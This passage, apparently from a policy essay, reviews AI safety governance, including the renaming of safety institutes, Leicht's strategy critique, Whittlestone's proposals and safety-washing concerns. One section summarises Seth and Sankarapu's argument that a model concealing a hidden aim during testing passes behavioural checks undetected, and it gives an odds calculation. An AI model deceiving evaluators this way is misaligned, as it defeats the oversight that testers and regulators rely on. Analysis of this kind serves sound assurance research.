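Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take a middle position in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They write that the renaming of the two institutes and the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact" each "has an independent cause", but that all of these shifts moved public attention away from testing for catastrophic risks before release. In their view, the rush to release products, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all push in this direction without anyone coordinating them.

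Several causes together fit the evidence better than any single cause, but they were not fully independent. Vance's speech, Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement and the renaming of Britain's institute all happened within a few days. The international network dropped "safety" from its name only after its two leading members had done so. Governments were watching each other, and the United States had more influence than most.

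Also, not all the changes went in the same direction. Britain increased its funding for alignment research after the renaming, and the International AI Safety Report came to focus more on frontier risks.

### How quickly to build

These causes matter for deciding how to use the attention that returned in 2026. One view is that political attention is brief, so governments should set up lasting bodies quickly and have their expertise ready for the next alarm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer in July 2026 that legislation sometimes comes in short bursts between long quiet periods. He thought a frightening event might suddenly create interest in strengthening the US centre. Members of Congress did take more interest in it, but the extra money had not arrived by November.

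Losing specialists has weakened other American offices. The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term, but staff cuts early in Trump's second term depleted this expertise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House was trying to strengthen its defences, as officials increasingly feared that AI could make it easier to create deadly pathogens. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) found that the cybersecurity agency, CISA, lacked the "bench strength" to advise on AI hacking, though some experts had doubted its effectiveness even before the cuts.

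Keeping specialists is not enough by itself. The US centre kept its own, but had little say over what happened to Anthropic's models.

Some of this expertise can sit outside government. The China Focus essay describes twelve rounds of talks on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University after 2019, which continued despite two changes of American president. Foundations paid for the talks, so no government could end them by cutting a budget. But even by the essay's account, such work rarely reaches policymakers, and informing policymakers is the main job of a government institute.

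### Leicht's case against the 2023 approach

Leicht agrees that the institutes were worth building, but disagrees with the attempt to pass binding rules at the same time. In December 2024 he wrote that the window opened by ChatGPT had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Campaigners had asked for rules against dangers that did not yet exist, and some politicians came to believe that AI-made pathogens were more imminent than the evidence justified. When studies found limited danger from the models of the time, the campaigners lost credibility. They had also provoked an organised opposition, which would be ready for the next fight.

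Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) argues that in 2023 many politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to have experts explain it, which let the experts add their warnings. By 2025, it says, politicians thought they understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the failed California safety bill, so few experts still seemed neutral.

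He thought the movement now lacked all three of the usual ways to win:

- Voters supported safety rules in polls but did not rank them among their priorities.
- Neither major American party had made them part of its programme.
- They were too costly to pass quietly with votes from both parties, because one side could always gain by attacking them.

Leicht warned against responding to this by presenting the same agenda under a new name, such as AI security, or by accepting "poisoned wins", such as state laws that might give opponents more to attack. A week later, he suggested on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that a greater variety of organisations and ideas could take more risks and be less vulnerable.

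Events have supported parts of this argument. Trump did revoke Biden's order, and by 2026 American liberals worried about AI far more than conservatives did. The bill to put the US centre into law won unanimous support in committee partly because it provided little money and no power to regulate, which broadly fits the argument's point about cost.

His advice on state laws looks weaker. SB 53 passed seven months after he wrote, and it gave California a law it could strengthen once AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. The Senate's 99–1 vote showed that state AI laws had defenders in both parties. His warning about new names doesn't fit Britain well either. Ministers said the work would stay the same, and the institute later gained influence, though it had dropped one politically awkward subject.

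Leicht acknowledged that his case for patience depended on AI risks growing gradually, with warnings before a disaster. The break-ins of 2026 were such warnings, and they came early enough to make new rules easier to justify. But nobody in 2023 could have been sure that warnings would come early enough, so campaigners who expected the first serious accident to be catastrophic had good reason not to wait.

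### Work that governments already want

A third approach is to plan for political interest to rise and fall. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends continuing to argue for safety while preparing detailed proposals for when concern next rises. She argues that campaigners should meanwhile look for measures that reduce AI risk and serve an aim governments already have. A government interested in growth might fund AI that speeds up vaccine development. One worried about national security might pay for experts who track what models can do, and almost any government has reason to prepare for an attack on its power supply.

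She insists that the second aim must be real, not a disguise. The British institute's work with the Home Office meets that test. It gave another department a reason to want the institute without requiring the institute to abandon research on loss of control.

The US centre shows the limits of this approach. Its work on hacking helped it survive in 2025, but that work overlapped with the job of the far more powerful NSA. When hacking became urgent, the overlap made it easier to leave the centre out. An institution that depends on a security aim may therefore need a task that the security agencies cannot easily take over.

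### When a weak institution does harm

All three approaches assume that a weak institution is better than none, which critics have disputed from the start. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) criticized world leaders for lending their legitimacy to the Bletchley Park summit. It also saw a warning sign in Rishi Sunak's interview with Elon Musk, whose safety record it called abysmal. If a summit or an institute convinces voters that someone is dealing with the problem, politicians have less reason to pass binding rules.

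Seth and Sankarapu have a more precise version of this worry. Laws increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden aims, but outside testers can usually observe only its behaviour. A model that conceals such an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. The problem can be written as

odds of a hidden aim after a pass = odds before × P(pass if hidden aim) / P(pass if none)

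Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that models without one always pass. If a model with a hidden aim would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If such a model would always pass, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many times testers repeat the test.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent testers cannot reproduce the check, or if the kind of evidence offered cannot support the claim. To find out how common the problem is, they compare the level of access to a model that a law's evidence assumes with the level outside testers normally get, and count a gap wherever testers get less. All seven sets of rules they examine in detail have at least one gap. They judge that better access could close the gap in the EU's rules, but that the methods now in wide use could not close the one in SB 53. They also consider it likely, though not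 proven, that later laws will copy the same weak standard of evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu want to build on the existing testing agreements by giving testers access to a model's internal workings. They do not conclude that governments should close their institutes. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and they are often good enough for less serious risks.

The best reply to the political objection is Leicht's argument that institutes build the credibility later rules will need. The earlier American cases support him, because removing a weak body did not clear the way for a better one. Congress was slow to replace the Office of Technology Assessment, and by late 2026 it had not replaced the Cyber Safety Review Board with anything stronger.

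Britain gives the critics more support. Ministers promised in 2024 to put the testing agreements into law, but two years later they were still relying on companies' cooperation. The institute may have made that delay easier to defend, although the government's wish for growth and American pressure against regulation would also explain the delay. The American bill to protect the US centre could limit regulation more directly, because it would stop governments from regulating an activity using what companies have told the centre about it.

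The danger of official approval depends partly on what testers publish. After the June 2026 restrictions, a developer could still tell customers that the US government had tested its model, but those customers might have no way to learn what the testers found.
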